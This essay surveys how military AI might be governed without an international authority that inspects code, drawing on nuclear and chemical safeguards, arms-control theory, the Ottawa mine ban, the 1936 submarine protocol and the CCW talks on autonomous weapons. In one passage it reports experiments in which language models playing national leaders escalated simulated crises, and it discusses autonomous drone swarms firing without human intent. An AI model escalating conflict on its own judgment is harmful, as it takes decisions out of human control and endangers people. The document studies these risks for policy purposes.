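# Governing military AI without a world authority that reviews code

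## Why no world authority reads the code of military AI

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use, from weapons that choose their own targets to software that sorts intelligence or advises commanders. Governments have debated limits on some of these uses at the United Nations since 2013. But no international body has the right to inspect the software, and the leading military powers show no sign of accepting such a body. Any restraint on military AI therefore has to come from treaties without inspectors, legal checks that each state runs on itself, declared policies, agreed conduct between rival forces, the terms on which companies sell their models, or inquiries after a strike has gone wrong.

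An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets by itself. Some ship-mounted defences against incoming missiles have long been able to work this way, because a human would react too late. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, regard these defences as forerunners of weapons that will search for targets in open and changing surroundings, but admit that the two are hard to distinguish. A decision-support system proposes targets, plans or assessments for a human to judge. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe command software from defence contractors that assigns tasks to drones and proposes "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The usual example of AI in nuclear command is early warning. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and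 the Future of Strategic Stability*, considers algorithms that would search sensor data for the pattern of a missile launch, so that leaders learn of an attack sooner.

### What a code-review authority would have to do

A code-review authority would be a world body with the right to inspect the software and models of military AI and to approve or reject them. Nobody has created one, but nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors do comparable work.

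The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. A state first declares its material and facilities. According to NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*, inspectors then verify the declaration on routine visits, compare each plant with its declared design, and can make special inspections where the state's information is inadequate. In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 such activities at over 1,300 sites and applied its safeguards to 190 states. Chemical weapons inspection also begins with declarations. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention must submit their first declarations within 30 days of joining, according to *Information About the Convention*, a summary by NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can also conduct a challenge inspection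 when a party requests one, investigate an alleged attack, and send samples to laboratories that must keep passing its proficiency tests. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for a student simulation of the organisation, lists these powers.

An equivalent for military AI would start with states declaring every model in military service, the machines it runs on and the weapons or decisions it affects. Inspectors would have to confirm that the declared model is the one in the weapon. They would need the right to visit undeclared computing sites, and laboratories where they could test a model and predict from the results how it would behave in combat. They would also have to decide whether the state may use the model. Nuclear inspectors have no such power; they report on whether material has stayed in peaceful use.

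Even the nuclear model covers less than it seems to. The five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) accept safeguards only under voluntary offers and only at selected facilities. A code-review authority would have to begin with several of these states. Inspectors also find it difficult to rule out undeclared activity, even when they are looking for a radioactive metal. Of the 137 states that had accepted both full safeguards and the additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, the IAEA could conclude for only 75 that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For 61 others, it could conclude this only for the material they had declared.

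### Four obstacles

A conventional program consists of rules that somebody wrote and a patient reader can follow. A trained model consists mostly of numbers, often billions, adjusted during training until the outputs fit the data. An inspector cannot tell from reading those numbers what the model will do with a new image. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons that their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz argue that all such verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can check against an objective standard, and that AI has no equivalent. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's inner workings in terms people understand, does not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.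 Testing helps only with the situations that the testers thought of.

Software also changes quickly. Altmann and Sauer point out that a single checkbox on an operator's screen may be all that separates a remotely controlled weapon from an autonomous one, and that a state could change the software back within minutes of an inspection. The nuclear agency's fastest inspections give a state as little as two hours' notice, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. That is too little time to clear out an enrichment plant but enough to install another version of a program. A model would also go out of date while its approval was still being processed.

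The authority also often could not tell from a model's code who would use it or for what, because the same model can serve a hospital, a bank and an air force. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons, and several of these companies have partnered with defence contractors. The authority would therefore need access to commercial laboratories as well as military bases.

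The last obstacle is that inspection could show a rival how to defeat the system. An inspector might learn which shapes a targeting system fails to recognise, or which false signals an early-warning algorithm accepts as real. Progress in interpretability would not remove this obstacle and might well make it worse, since a tool that let inspectors read a model reliably would also show them its weaknesses. Altmann and Sauer judged in 2017 that no state would let others inspect the software that runs its weapons. They did not survey official positions, but a general theory explains the reluctance.

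### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a deal must make one side's arming visible enough for the other to detect cheating, without exposing so much else that the inspected side becomes easier to attack or outmatch. They use this to explain why rivals fail to agree on the same balance of power at a lower level of spending. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat, but that doesn't explain why a state would refuse inspections that could prove its honesty.

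Their model has two states. State B could arm in secret. State A offers B a better settlement in return for restraint and watches for signs of cheating; if it finds any, the deal ends and both sides fall back into an arms race or a war. B keeps its word as long as the reward it risks losing outweighs what it could gain. With the model's discount on later payoffs left out, the condition is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

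Here τ is the chance that monitoring detects a secret arming effort in a given period, and λ is the chance that the effort succeeds in that period. S is the value the deal saves by sparing both sides the conflict. G is what B gains from its new arms, compared with its position after punishment, and k is the cost of the effort. B loses its reward if the effort succeeds, because the new weapon then becomes known, or if the effort fails and A notices it. The smallest τ that satisfies the condition is the minimum transparency the deal needs.

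There is also a maximum level of access. Inspectors looking for hidden weapons see other things too, and the more they see, the better A's prospects in a conflict. Beyond some level of access, A would gain more by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the deal. A deal with inspectors is possible only if the minimum access needed is no greater than the maximum tolerable. If A's own satellites and spies can provide the minimum, inspectors are unnecessary and the problem does not arise.

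An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Peace is worth 100 points to the two states together, and without a deal each ends up with 40, so S is 20. In the first case, B could secretly build missile silos. The programme has a 20 per cent chance of success in each period, would gain B 50 points if it succeeded and takes 2 points to attempt, so cheating is worth 0.2 × 50 − 2, or 8 points. Deterring B requires a 40 per cent chance that it loses the 20-point reward, and the condition gives a τ of 25 per cent. If satellites would spot the digging 90 per cent of the time, the deal holds without inspectors.

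Suppose an attempt to arm with forbidden targeting software has a 50 per cent chance of success, because the software is quick to write and install. Success brings a gain of 36 points and the attempt has a cost of 1, so cheating has an expected value of 17 points, which raises the minimum τ to 70 per cent. Satellites cannot detect software, so inspectors would have to do all the detection. If B shut the inspectors out and armed openly, it would have an even chance of 76 or 40 points, or an expected 57 after the cost. Any deal that B would keep therefore leaves A at most 43. Suppose also that A's prospects in a conflict start at 40 points and rise by 1.5 for every ten percentage points of detection, as its inspectors learn what the software misses. They reach 43 at 20 per cent detection, which is the most B can tolerate. The deal needs 70 per cent, so no deal is possible, even if the minimum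 were half as high.

The historical cases that Coe and Vaynman examine follow this pattern fairly closely. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, since these took years to build in open shipyards. They failed to limit air and land forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how depleted its stocks were. A military whose AI works less well than it advertises would have the same motive. In the 1970s the superpowers capped missiles in fixed silos, which satellites could count. Limits on mobile missiles required inspectors, and the two sides agreed to them only after American negotiators devised narrower inspections. Inspectors would have access to one production facility, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Clever engineering can evidently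 soften the trade-off, and current schemes to verify limits on AI without reading code attempt something similar.

A neutral world authority could, in principle, inspect everything and report only whether a state had complied. Coe and Vaynman accept this but doubt it would work in practice, because a state may suspect the inspectors of partiality or expect its enemy to infiltrate them. Iraq had grounds to suspect infiltration in the 1990s, when the CIA penetrated the United Nations inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to his palaces and to the office that ran his personal security. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and it contributed to the invasion of 2003.

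How much the theory explains is open to dispute. The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's cases make up almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries, but that figure measures the size of the races, not how much of the arming the trade-off caused. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that one should ask why adversaries negotiate at all before asking how they could enforce an agreement. For military AI, it is hard to tell whether objections to inspectors or a lack of interest in limits prevents an agreement, since a government that sees no advantage in limits never has to explain what it dislikes about inspectors.

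### Why nuclear inspection does not carry over

Almost every technology is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. States have agreed to intrusive inspection of nuclear plants, so dual use alone cannot rule out such inspection for AI. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) distinguish two properties covered by the term. The first is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. The second is integration, or how widely the technology is used in the armed forces and the economy. The more widely it is used, the more an inspector learns about matters outside the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time, and compared these classifications with the record of arms control.

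| | Niche technology | Integrated technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, combat aircraft: limits that rely on intelligence or restricted inspection |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: limits with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons, spacecraft after 1970: almost no agreements |

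Nuclear technology is hard to judge from outside, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But it is isolated from other military technology, so an inspector who walks through a reactor building learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. In the bottom right corner of the table, which Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone, a deal needs inspection so close that it would reveal too much. Their main example is anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it, and by the 1980s satellites served much of the armed forces and a growing part of commerce. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree on limits and failed each time.

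Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to end up in the dead zone too, because signs of its purpose are hidden in opaque code and the same methods are used in other weapons and commercial products. They offer this as a forecast in their conclusion, not as a finding. Their data set leaves out technologies that only form part of a weapon or improve one, which describes a good deal of military AI. They explain that such technologies would have seemed to support the theory even where states had little to gain from limits. Their reasoning still seems sound for most targeting and planning software. For technologies like this, they suggest that states should manage behaviour instead of capabilities. The drawback is that others can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

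### What rivals have to fear

Weisiger's question still needs an answer, because rivals who cannot inspect each other will accept rules only if they see some danger in having none. That danger comes from crisis instability, in which each side in a crisis has reason to strike first or escalate quickly, and from arms-race instability, in which each side has reason to build or deploy faster because it expects the other to do so.

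AI could worsen a crisis by shortening the time for decisions. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and reported a malfunction. Long-range missiles left between ten and thirty minutes for such a judgment. Horowitz describes how a fast conventional war driven by AI might remove that time. Leaders who fear defeat before they can deliberate may plan to launch on warning, or may authorise subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons. An early-warning algorithm could also make errors, because its developers would have to train it on simulated attacks for lack of real ones. Officers who trusted it too much might then accept a false alarm.

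Autonomous military systems may also trigger one another. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms of armed drones close together during a crisis, each with software that must react to signs of attack in a fraction of a second. If the software mistook a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, it could start an exchange of fire that no human intended. Neither side could test beforehand how the swarms would interact, because neither has the other's software. Civilian algorithms have already interacted in harmful or absurd ways. In April 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. Automated trading was heavily involved in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices collapsed until safeguards suspended trading. Rival armies have no shared authority that could stop them all at once, as the stock exchange could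 with its traders. Fujimoto and Benz review experiments in which language models playing national leaders in simulated crises also escalated, sometimes suddenly.

Similar reasoning drives the race to deploy military AI. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would not hand lethal decisions to machines, but conceded that it might have to reconsider if a competitor did. Software is easy to copy and steal, so a lead may not last. Secrecy also leaves each side guessing about the other's progress, which speeds up a race that inspection might have slowed.

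Horowitz gives equal room to the good arguments on the other side. Armed forces want weapons that work and dislike giving up control of them. Faster detection of a launch could give a leader more time to decide. Submarines also seem easier to hide from AI-assisted tracking than the alarming accounts assume. Horowitz thinks much depends on how far a nuclear power trusts its ability to retaliate after a first strike, because a more confident power has less reason to take risks with AI. Horowitz acknowledges that the evidence is too thin to settle the matter. Altmann and Sauer belong to a committee that campaigns for robot arms control, and their market examples show that algorithms can get out of control but don't establish that armed swarms will. Still, an accidental war would hurt both sides, so even hostile governments have a reason to talk.

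### Forbidding a purpose

Even if it could be verified, a ban on the technology itself would fail because nobody would give up the civilian benefits. The Chemical Weapons Convention solved this problem for chemicals. Under Article II, toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them count as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and held in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical attack, law enforcement, and military uses that do not depend on toxicity. For example, police may use tear gas for riot control, but nobody may use it as a method of warfare. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. It covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet, while still allowing uses such as fertiliser production.

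Applied to AI, the idea would leave image recognition, route planning and language models unrestricted and forbid particular military uses of them. Altmann and Sauer cite a close military precedent, the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which protects soldiers' eyes without restricting any other use of lasers. They want a ban on autonomous weapons to work the same way, by limiting a practice.

The analogy with chemical weapons is weaker on evidence. A chemical inspector can compare the tonnes in a warehouse with what the factory next door could plausibly use, and a mismatch suggests a forbidden purpose. Software offers no comparable quantity to measure. A model for sorting photographs of vehicles looks much the same whether the user means to manage traffic or to bomb a convoy, so its purpose shows in how it is used. A purpose-based rule for AI can protect legitimate work about as well as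 the chemical rule does, but enforcing it has to rely on observable conduct and on records of who decided what.

### Prohibition, transparency and accountability

Rules that don't need an authority to review code fall into three families. Prohibitions forbid a weapon, a target or a practice, and work best where outsiders can find traces of a breach without anyone's permission. Under transparency rules, states share information such as a policy, a planned exercise or the cause of an accident. Most confidence-building measures belong to this family; they lower the risk of misreading a rival without limiting its arms. Because each government decides how much to reveal, these rules seldom run into the ceiling in Coe and Vaynman's model, but they may also reveal very little. Accountability rules establish who must answer for a decision and to whom, such as a commander before a court, a ministry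 before its own lawyers or a supplier under a contract. The software can stay secret as long as somebody keeps a record of how people used it. Many instruments combine these families. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, bans a weapon, requires declarations and provides for investigations.

Anyone drafting such a rule has to answer the same five questions. What does it forbid? Which legitimate uses does it still allow? Who judges whether a party has complied, and does the judge depend on that party? What can an outsider observe without the party's help? What happens to the rule in war, when parties are most tempted to break it and outsiders have the least access?

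Even well-established inspection can fail on the last of these. After the military attacks on Iran in June 2025, the IAEA carried out two inspections at the Bushehr power plant in late August, but by 3 September it had received no accounting reports on any of the country's safeguarded facilities since the attacks (IAEA, 2025). In January 2026 the agency warned Iran that without declarations and access it could not conclude that nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use. Iran replied that acts of aggression and continuing threats had made the normal application of safeguards legally untenable (IAEA, 2026).

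## The mine ban treaty: a prohibition without inspectors

The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel landmines and has no inspectorate. Its members have nonetheless destroyed more than 55 million mines, so it is a good test of whether a weapons ban can work when nobody has a standing right to inspect arsenals. A landmine also resembles an autonomous weapon in that no soldier decides at the moment of the explosion whom it will hurt.

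Governments first tried to regulate mines instead of banning them. A protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, set rules for marked minefields. Many armies ignored the rules, and some deliberately used mines against civilians. As a result, there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries by the mid-1990s, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022). CCW members can adopt new rules only by consensus, and at a conference in 1995 just 14 states supported a ban.

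Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate outside the UN, together with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental organisations. The American delegation left the final talks in Oslo after the others rejected its proposals. Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, said the pro-ban states "were not prepared to pay any price" for American participation, the Arms Control Association reported at the time. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty, and it entered into force in March 1999. The United States, Russia and China have never joined.

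### A short promise and a careful definition

Members undertake "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. The convention defines these as mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". Mines that a vehicle sets off remain legal, even if they carry an anti-handling device that kills anyone who tries to move them. Mines that a soldier detonates on command are also legal. These include the Claymore, a small mine that fires steel balls in one direction, but rigging the same mine to a tripwire makes it unlawful.

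The definition and the compliance procedure were among the most contested parts of the Oslo talks, according to the Acronym Institute. Scharre and Lamberth think the drafters understood that a flat prohibition stigmatises a weapon better than a list of conditions, so they put the exceptions that governments insisted on in the treaty's detailed provisions.

A new member has four years to destroy its stockpile and ten to clear its mined land, though it can request an extension for clearance. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) gives the latest results from Landmine Monitor, the annual survey published by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Ninety-four countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, and 32 have cleared every known minefield on their territory, including Croatia in March 2026.

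### Who checks

Each member reports every year to the UN Secretary-General under Article 7. The report lists the mines the country holds by type, the mines it has destroyed or kept for training, and the location of its minefields. The government itself supplies all of this information.

Under Article 8, a member that doubts another's compliance can send it a request for clarification through the Secretary-General, and the other government has 28 days to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, a meeting of the parties can vote by majority to send a fact-finding mission of up to nine experts for up to 14 days. The host must let them in but may restrict access to protect sensitive equipment and information. A guide to the procedure by VERTIC, a research group that specialises in verification, explains that a government can also volunteer to receive a mission as a confidence-building measure.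 The Acronym Institute described the arrangement as "a warm and fuzzy version of traditional verification". Members judge one another, and they may have political reasons to ignore violations.

Landmine Monitor does much of the routine checking that an inspectorate would do. It can do this because mines leave evidence in public places. Victims arrive at hospitals, and deminers dig up intact mines whose type and markings may point to a manufacturer. Establishing who laid the mines is harder. The 2026 survey found evidence of new mines on the border between Thailand and Cambodia, both treaty members, but could not confirm who was responsible, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

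Casualty figures are a poor measure of whether members comply, because old mines can go on killing people even when every member obeys the ban. Landmine Monitor's earlier editions counted 7,073 people killed or injured in 2020 and 4,710 in 2022. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a summary by the mine-clearance charity MAG, reports at least 6,929 for 2025, up 10 per cent on 2024. About 84 per cent of the victims were civilians. The count also includes casualties from other unexploded munitions, and half of the casualties occurred in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty. In Syria the number rose by more than 50 per cent, largely because people were returning home to contaminated land after the fall of the Assad government.

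### Five withdrawals and a suspension

Under Article 20 of the treaty, a member can leave six months after it gives notice and explains its reasons. If it is fighting a war when the six months end, the withdrawal takes effect only after the war. The drafters evidently wanted to stop governments from abandoning the ban when they most wanted mines. The clause also gives a government that fears invasion a reason to leave before a war starts.

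Five governments withdrew from the treaty in 2025. Human Rights Watch (2025) records that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania filed their withdrawals on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. The Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. No humanitarian disarmament treaty had lost so many members before, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. All five governments cited the danger from Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Lebanon joined in the meantime, so membership fell by four, from 166 to 162.

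Ukraine could not leave in this way because it was already at war. It announced a withdrawal on 29 June 2025 (The Star, *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high*, 2025), but under Article 20 the withdrawal would not have taken effect until the fighting ended. In July the government instead declared that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war. According to UN News (2025), its position is that a state fighting an international armed conflict may suspend certain treaty obligations.

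The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. It is hard to argue that the parties to the mine ban treaty did not foresee war, since its first article applies "under any circumstances" and its twentieth includes a rule for members at war. Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among the states that formally objected. In December 2025 the members' annual meeting concluded that the convention does not allow suspension and that Ukraine remains bound, according to NPA's *States Parties Affirm*, an account by a Norwegian humanitarian organisation that clears mines.

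Ukraine has not reversed its decision. Landmine Monitor reported signs of Ukrainian mine use in 2025, including mines apparently dropped by drones. In November 2026 it listed Ukraine among the states using mines, along with Russia, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran. None of the five states that left the treaty is on that list, although Global Rift reports that NATO members on the eastern flank are planning to lay mines again.

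### Were the withdrawals prudent?

Defenders of the withdrawals first point out that Russia never accepted the ban. Ukraine's foreign ministry argues that Russia's mass use of mines has created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". Finland shares a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia, and minefields can slow an advance over ground that a small army cannot hold everywhere. Military analysts made the same point about Ukraine in The Star's report. Some modern mines deactivate themselves after a set time, which reduces the danger to civilians after a war. A government that waited for an invasion before giving notice would also be unable to leave the treaty during the war.

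Opponents of the withdrawals answer that mines mainly hurt the people they are meant to defend. NPA expects clearing Ukraine of mines to take several decades. At least 22 member states, the International Committee of the Red Cross and more than 100 Nobel laureates expressed concern about the withdrawals. Opponents also worry that if a humanitarian rule binds a country only until it feels threatened, other governments will treat other treaties the same way. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) already lists new production, acquisition and use as threats to the ban.

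The military argument for anti-personnel mines is less certain than its advocates suggest. The treaty leaves members free to use anti-vehicle mines, command-detonated mines, artillery and armed drones. The argument depends on how much anti-personnel mines would add to these, and neither camp offers figures. The withdrawals at least followed the procedure the members had agreed on. Ukraine has a better excuse than the states that withdrew, but its suspension does more damage to the principle, because if a state can suspend the ban when attacked, the ban applies only in peacetime.

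### Submarines and the Dönitz judgment

An earlier rule, the London Protocol of 1936, broke down far more completely. It required submarines to follow the same law as surface warships when they attacked merchant vessels. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship before putting the passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. A lifeboat counted as safe only if the weather was suitable and land or another ship was near. Germany accepted the protocol in the year it was signed.

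Submarines could hardly obey it, because they depend on concealment and were easy to ram or shell once they surfaced to give a warning. They also had no room for a captured crew. The problem had already appeared in the First World War. German submarines at first gave warnings and searched ships, but Britain had armed its merchant vessels and told their captains to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. Germany abandoned restraint in stages and declared unrestricted submarine warfare in January 1917.

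The second failure was quicker. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, Hitler ordered German submarines to observe the rules. Britain again armed its merchant ships, and even unarmed ones could now report a submarine's position by radio. Within weeks Germany permitted attacks without warning on ships that were clearly hostile, sailed without lights near the British Isles, or used their radios after being stopped. Other navies followed. Hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan.

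After the war the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg tried Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines and later its whole navy. In its 1946 judgment the tribunal declined to convict him for attacks on armed British merchant ships. It did find that he had breached the protocol, because German submarines had sunk neutral ships without warning in declared zones and because he had ordered crews not to rescue survivors. But the judges also had evidence that in May 1940 the British Admiralty had ordered all ships in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, to be sunk on sight. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet, told the tribunal in written answers that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare from its first day in the war.

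The tribunal therefore did not base Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of submarine law. He received ten years for waging aggressive war and for other war crimes. The judges left the protocol in force, but nobody was punished for breaking it, and it is difficult to see how a court could have punished those breaches without also condemning the winning side.

### Why some bans survive war

The usual explanation for this record is that bans hold when a weapon is of little use or carries a stigma, and fail when rivals gain by breaking them. In Scharre and Lamberth's fuller account, states have to want the ban, which depends on whether they find the weapon more horrible than useful, and the ban has to be workable. A workable ban needs a clear line that armies can obey in practice, some way for each side to see what the other is doing, and the participation of the states that matter. The cases below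 follow their account, with the mine ban brought up to date.

| Weapon and rule | Military value | Result in war |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 ban | Low, since armies may still dazzle an enemy temporarily | Held so far |
| Expanding bullets, 1899 ban | Real: they stop a person more reliably | Mostly held |
| Poison gas, 1925 ban on use | Real: it forces the enemy to fight in masks | Mostly held between powers that could retaliate |
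| Submarines against merchant ships, 1936 limits | Very high | Collapsed within weeks |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 ban | Disputed, and higher for states that fear invasion | Most members still comply; five left and Ukraine declared a suspension |

Low military value explains the restraint over blinding lasers well, but not the restraint over expanding bullets, which police forces choose because they work. Stigma doesn't fully explain the restraint over gas either. Germany murdered people with gas on a vast scale in the Second World War but did not use it against armies that could retaliate with gas. Britain, France and the Soviet Union had declared that the 1925 ban would no longer bind them if an enemy broke it, so each side knew that using gas risked retaliation.

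The mine ban has no mechanism for reciprocity. Members may not make reservations, and they must forgo mines even against an enemy that uses them. Finland's promise not to lay mines brought no Russian restraint in return. The ban was sustained by stigma and by the fact that many members had no plans to use mines anyway. The stigma also influenced countries outside the treaty. In 2014 the United States pledged not to use anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula, though the Trump administration dropped that policy in 2020. Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed how countries near Russia judged their need for mines.

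Scharre and Lamberth anticipated this in 2022, when they wrote that other nations might look at Ukraine and wonder whether the goodwill from signing was worth the loss of a useful weapon. Their theory passed that test, although "military value" is hard to pin down because it is easy to call a weapon valuable after states have refused to give it up. Their conclusion that an agreement's legal status makes little or no difference is less convincing. Five governments gave formal notice and waited six months before they were free to acquire mines, and Ukraine built a legal argument even while fighting for its survival. The law slowed these countries' exit and made it public, although it did not preserve the ban there.

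### What carries over to software

The mine treaty forbids a way of triggering an explosion, but it doesn't forbid explosives. The bans on chemical weapons and blinding lasers also leave the underlying technology legal. A proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would likewise forbid only a way of choosing a target. Scharre and Lamberth advise drafters of bans on new weapons to focus on the intended effect, because technical details quickly become outdated. They also warn that "no AI" could never be as clear a line as "no gas", because almost nobody agrees on what counts as AI.

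Destroying stockpiles did the most to make the mine ban last, but it has no real equivalent for software. Finland blew up about a million mines after it joined the treaty in 2012, so it did not get its old arsenal back when it left. A state could restore deleted software from a single hidden copy. Six months' notice of withdrawal would therefore give neighbours little protection if the departing state could install the forbidden program on the first day after its exit.

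Outside monitoring would also lose most of its evidence. A recovered mine shows how it was meant to explode, but the wreck of a drone may not show whether a person or a program chose the target. Scharre and Lamberth suggest banning something visible instead, such as all small armed drones, whatever software they run. Observers could check compliance much as they do for the mine ban. But the rule would also ban remotely piloted drones, which both armies in Ukraine rely on heavily, so the states with the most experience of these weapons would be the least likely to sign.

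A rule that permits autonomous weapons but requires an operator to approve each target faces the same problem that made the submarine protocol fail. Approval takes time and usually needs a radio link. An enemy who jams the link leaves the drone in the same position as the surfaced submarine, unable to carry out its attack without breaking the rule. Britain was entitled to arm its merchant ships, and an army is entitled to jam drones attacking it, so even lawful self-defence would push the other side towards a violation. Drafters would have to specify what the weapon must do when it loses contact, and armies would have to accept that it will sometimes return or crash without attacking.

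## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have spent more than a decade in Geneva trying to agree on rules for autonomous weapons. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty whose consensus rule led supporters of a mine ban to negotiate elsewhere. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on the elements of a possible agreement. In November the treaty's members failed to open negotiations on binding law, although most wanted to.

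### A forum in which any state can block

The CCW is a framework agreement with five protocols, including the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. A new protocol needs the consent of all 128 parties. They have passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting. Routine meetings can also achieve very little. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, described an annual meeting that had been shortened from three days to one. Delegates skipped the general debate, set the dates of the 2026 expert sessions and finished after 31 minutes.

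Talks on autonomous weapons began with informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. The parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). In 2023 they gave it three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the group's 30 days of formal meetings. In 2024 he introduced a "rolling text", a draft he revised as discussions continued.

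### The rolling text of December 2025

The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) uses "LAWS" to mean "lethal autonomous weapon systems". Delegations accepted its wording only provisionally, on the understanding that no part was agreed until they reached consensus on the whole text.

It starts with a definition, which diplomats prefer to call a characterisation. An autonomous weapon is "a functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set its target parameters beforehand, or if the user intends to destroy only equipment. Most decision-support systems fall outside the definition.

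Under the two-tier rules, states would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and restrict the use of all others. The ban would cover weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are indiscriminate by nature, or otherwise cannot comply with international humanitarian law (IHL). States would not be allowed to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer banned weapons, except for the few they need for training and developing countermeasures.

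Another prohibition depends on the situation. It bars the use of an autonomous weapon wherever the user cannot foresee and contain the attack's effects as well as IHL requires there. A weapon that targets ships might therefore be lawful in empty ocean but unlawful near a fishing port.

For weapons that are not banned, the text requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to ensure it. States should limit the types of target that a weapon can engage by itself, as well as the duration, area and number of engagements. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, for example by learning during an attack. Operators should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should destroy or disable itself. States should also keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

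All of these operational limits are advice, because they are worded with "should". They also contain no numbers, so a state could set a time limit of ten minutes or ten days and claim to have followed the same clause. The duties that apply after something has gone wrong are stronger. States "must" hold individuals accountable, suppress violations, and have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law.

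### Each state judges itself

The state that owns or uses the weapon applies all of these tests. Its commanders decide whether they can foresee the effects of an attack. Its lawyers review the weapon before deployment, and its investigators look into any incident. The text does not name anyone outside the government who should receive their findings.

The text only encourages a "voluntary exchange" between states on how they carry out legal reviews, and it lets them withhold information for reasons of national security or commercial secrecy, so a government could follow every clause without revealing anything. By contrast, members of the mine ban treaty have to report every year and answer one another's questions.

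This arrangement avoids the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, because no government has to expose its software to a rival. That is probably part of why military powers were willing to discuss the text. But no government can learn from the agreement whether its rivals are complying. The text can still influence armed forces that take legal advice seriously, because it gives their lawyers agreed questions to ask.

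### The last day in September

The draft became stricter in some respects during 2026. The version the chair circulated in July required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) shows in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC urged governments to keep these requirements, but regretted that the draft no longer restricted the weapons to military targets.

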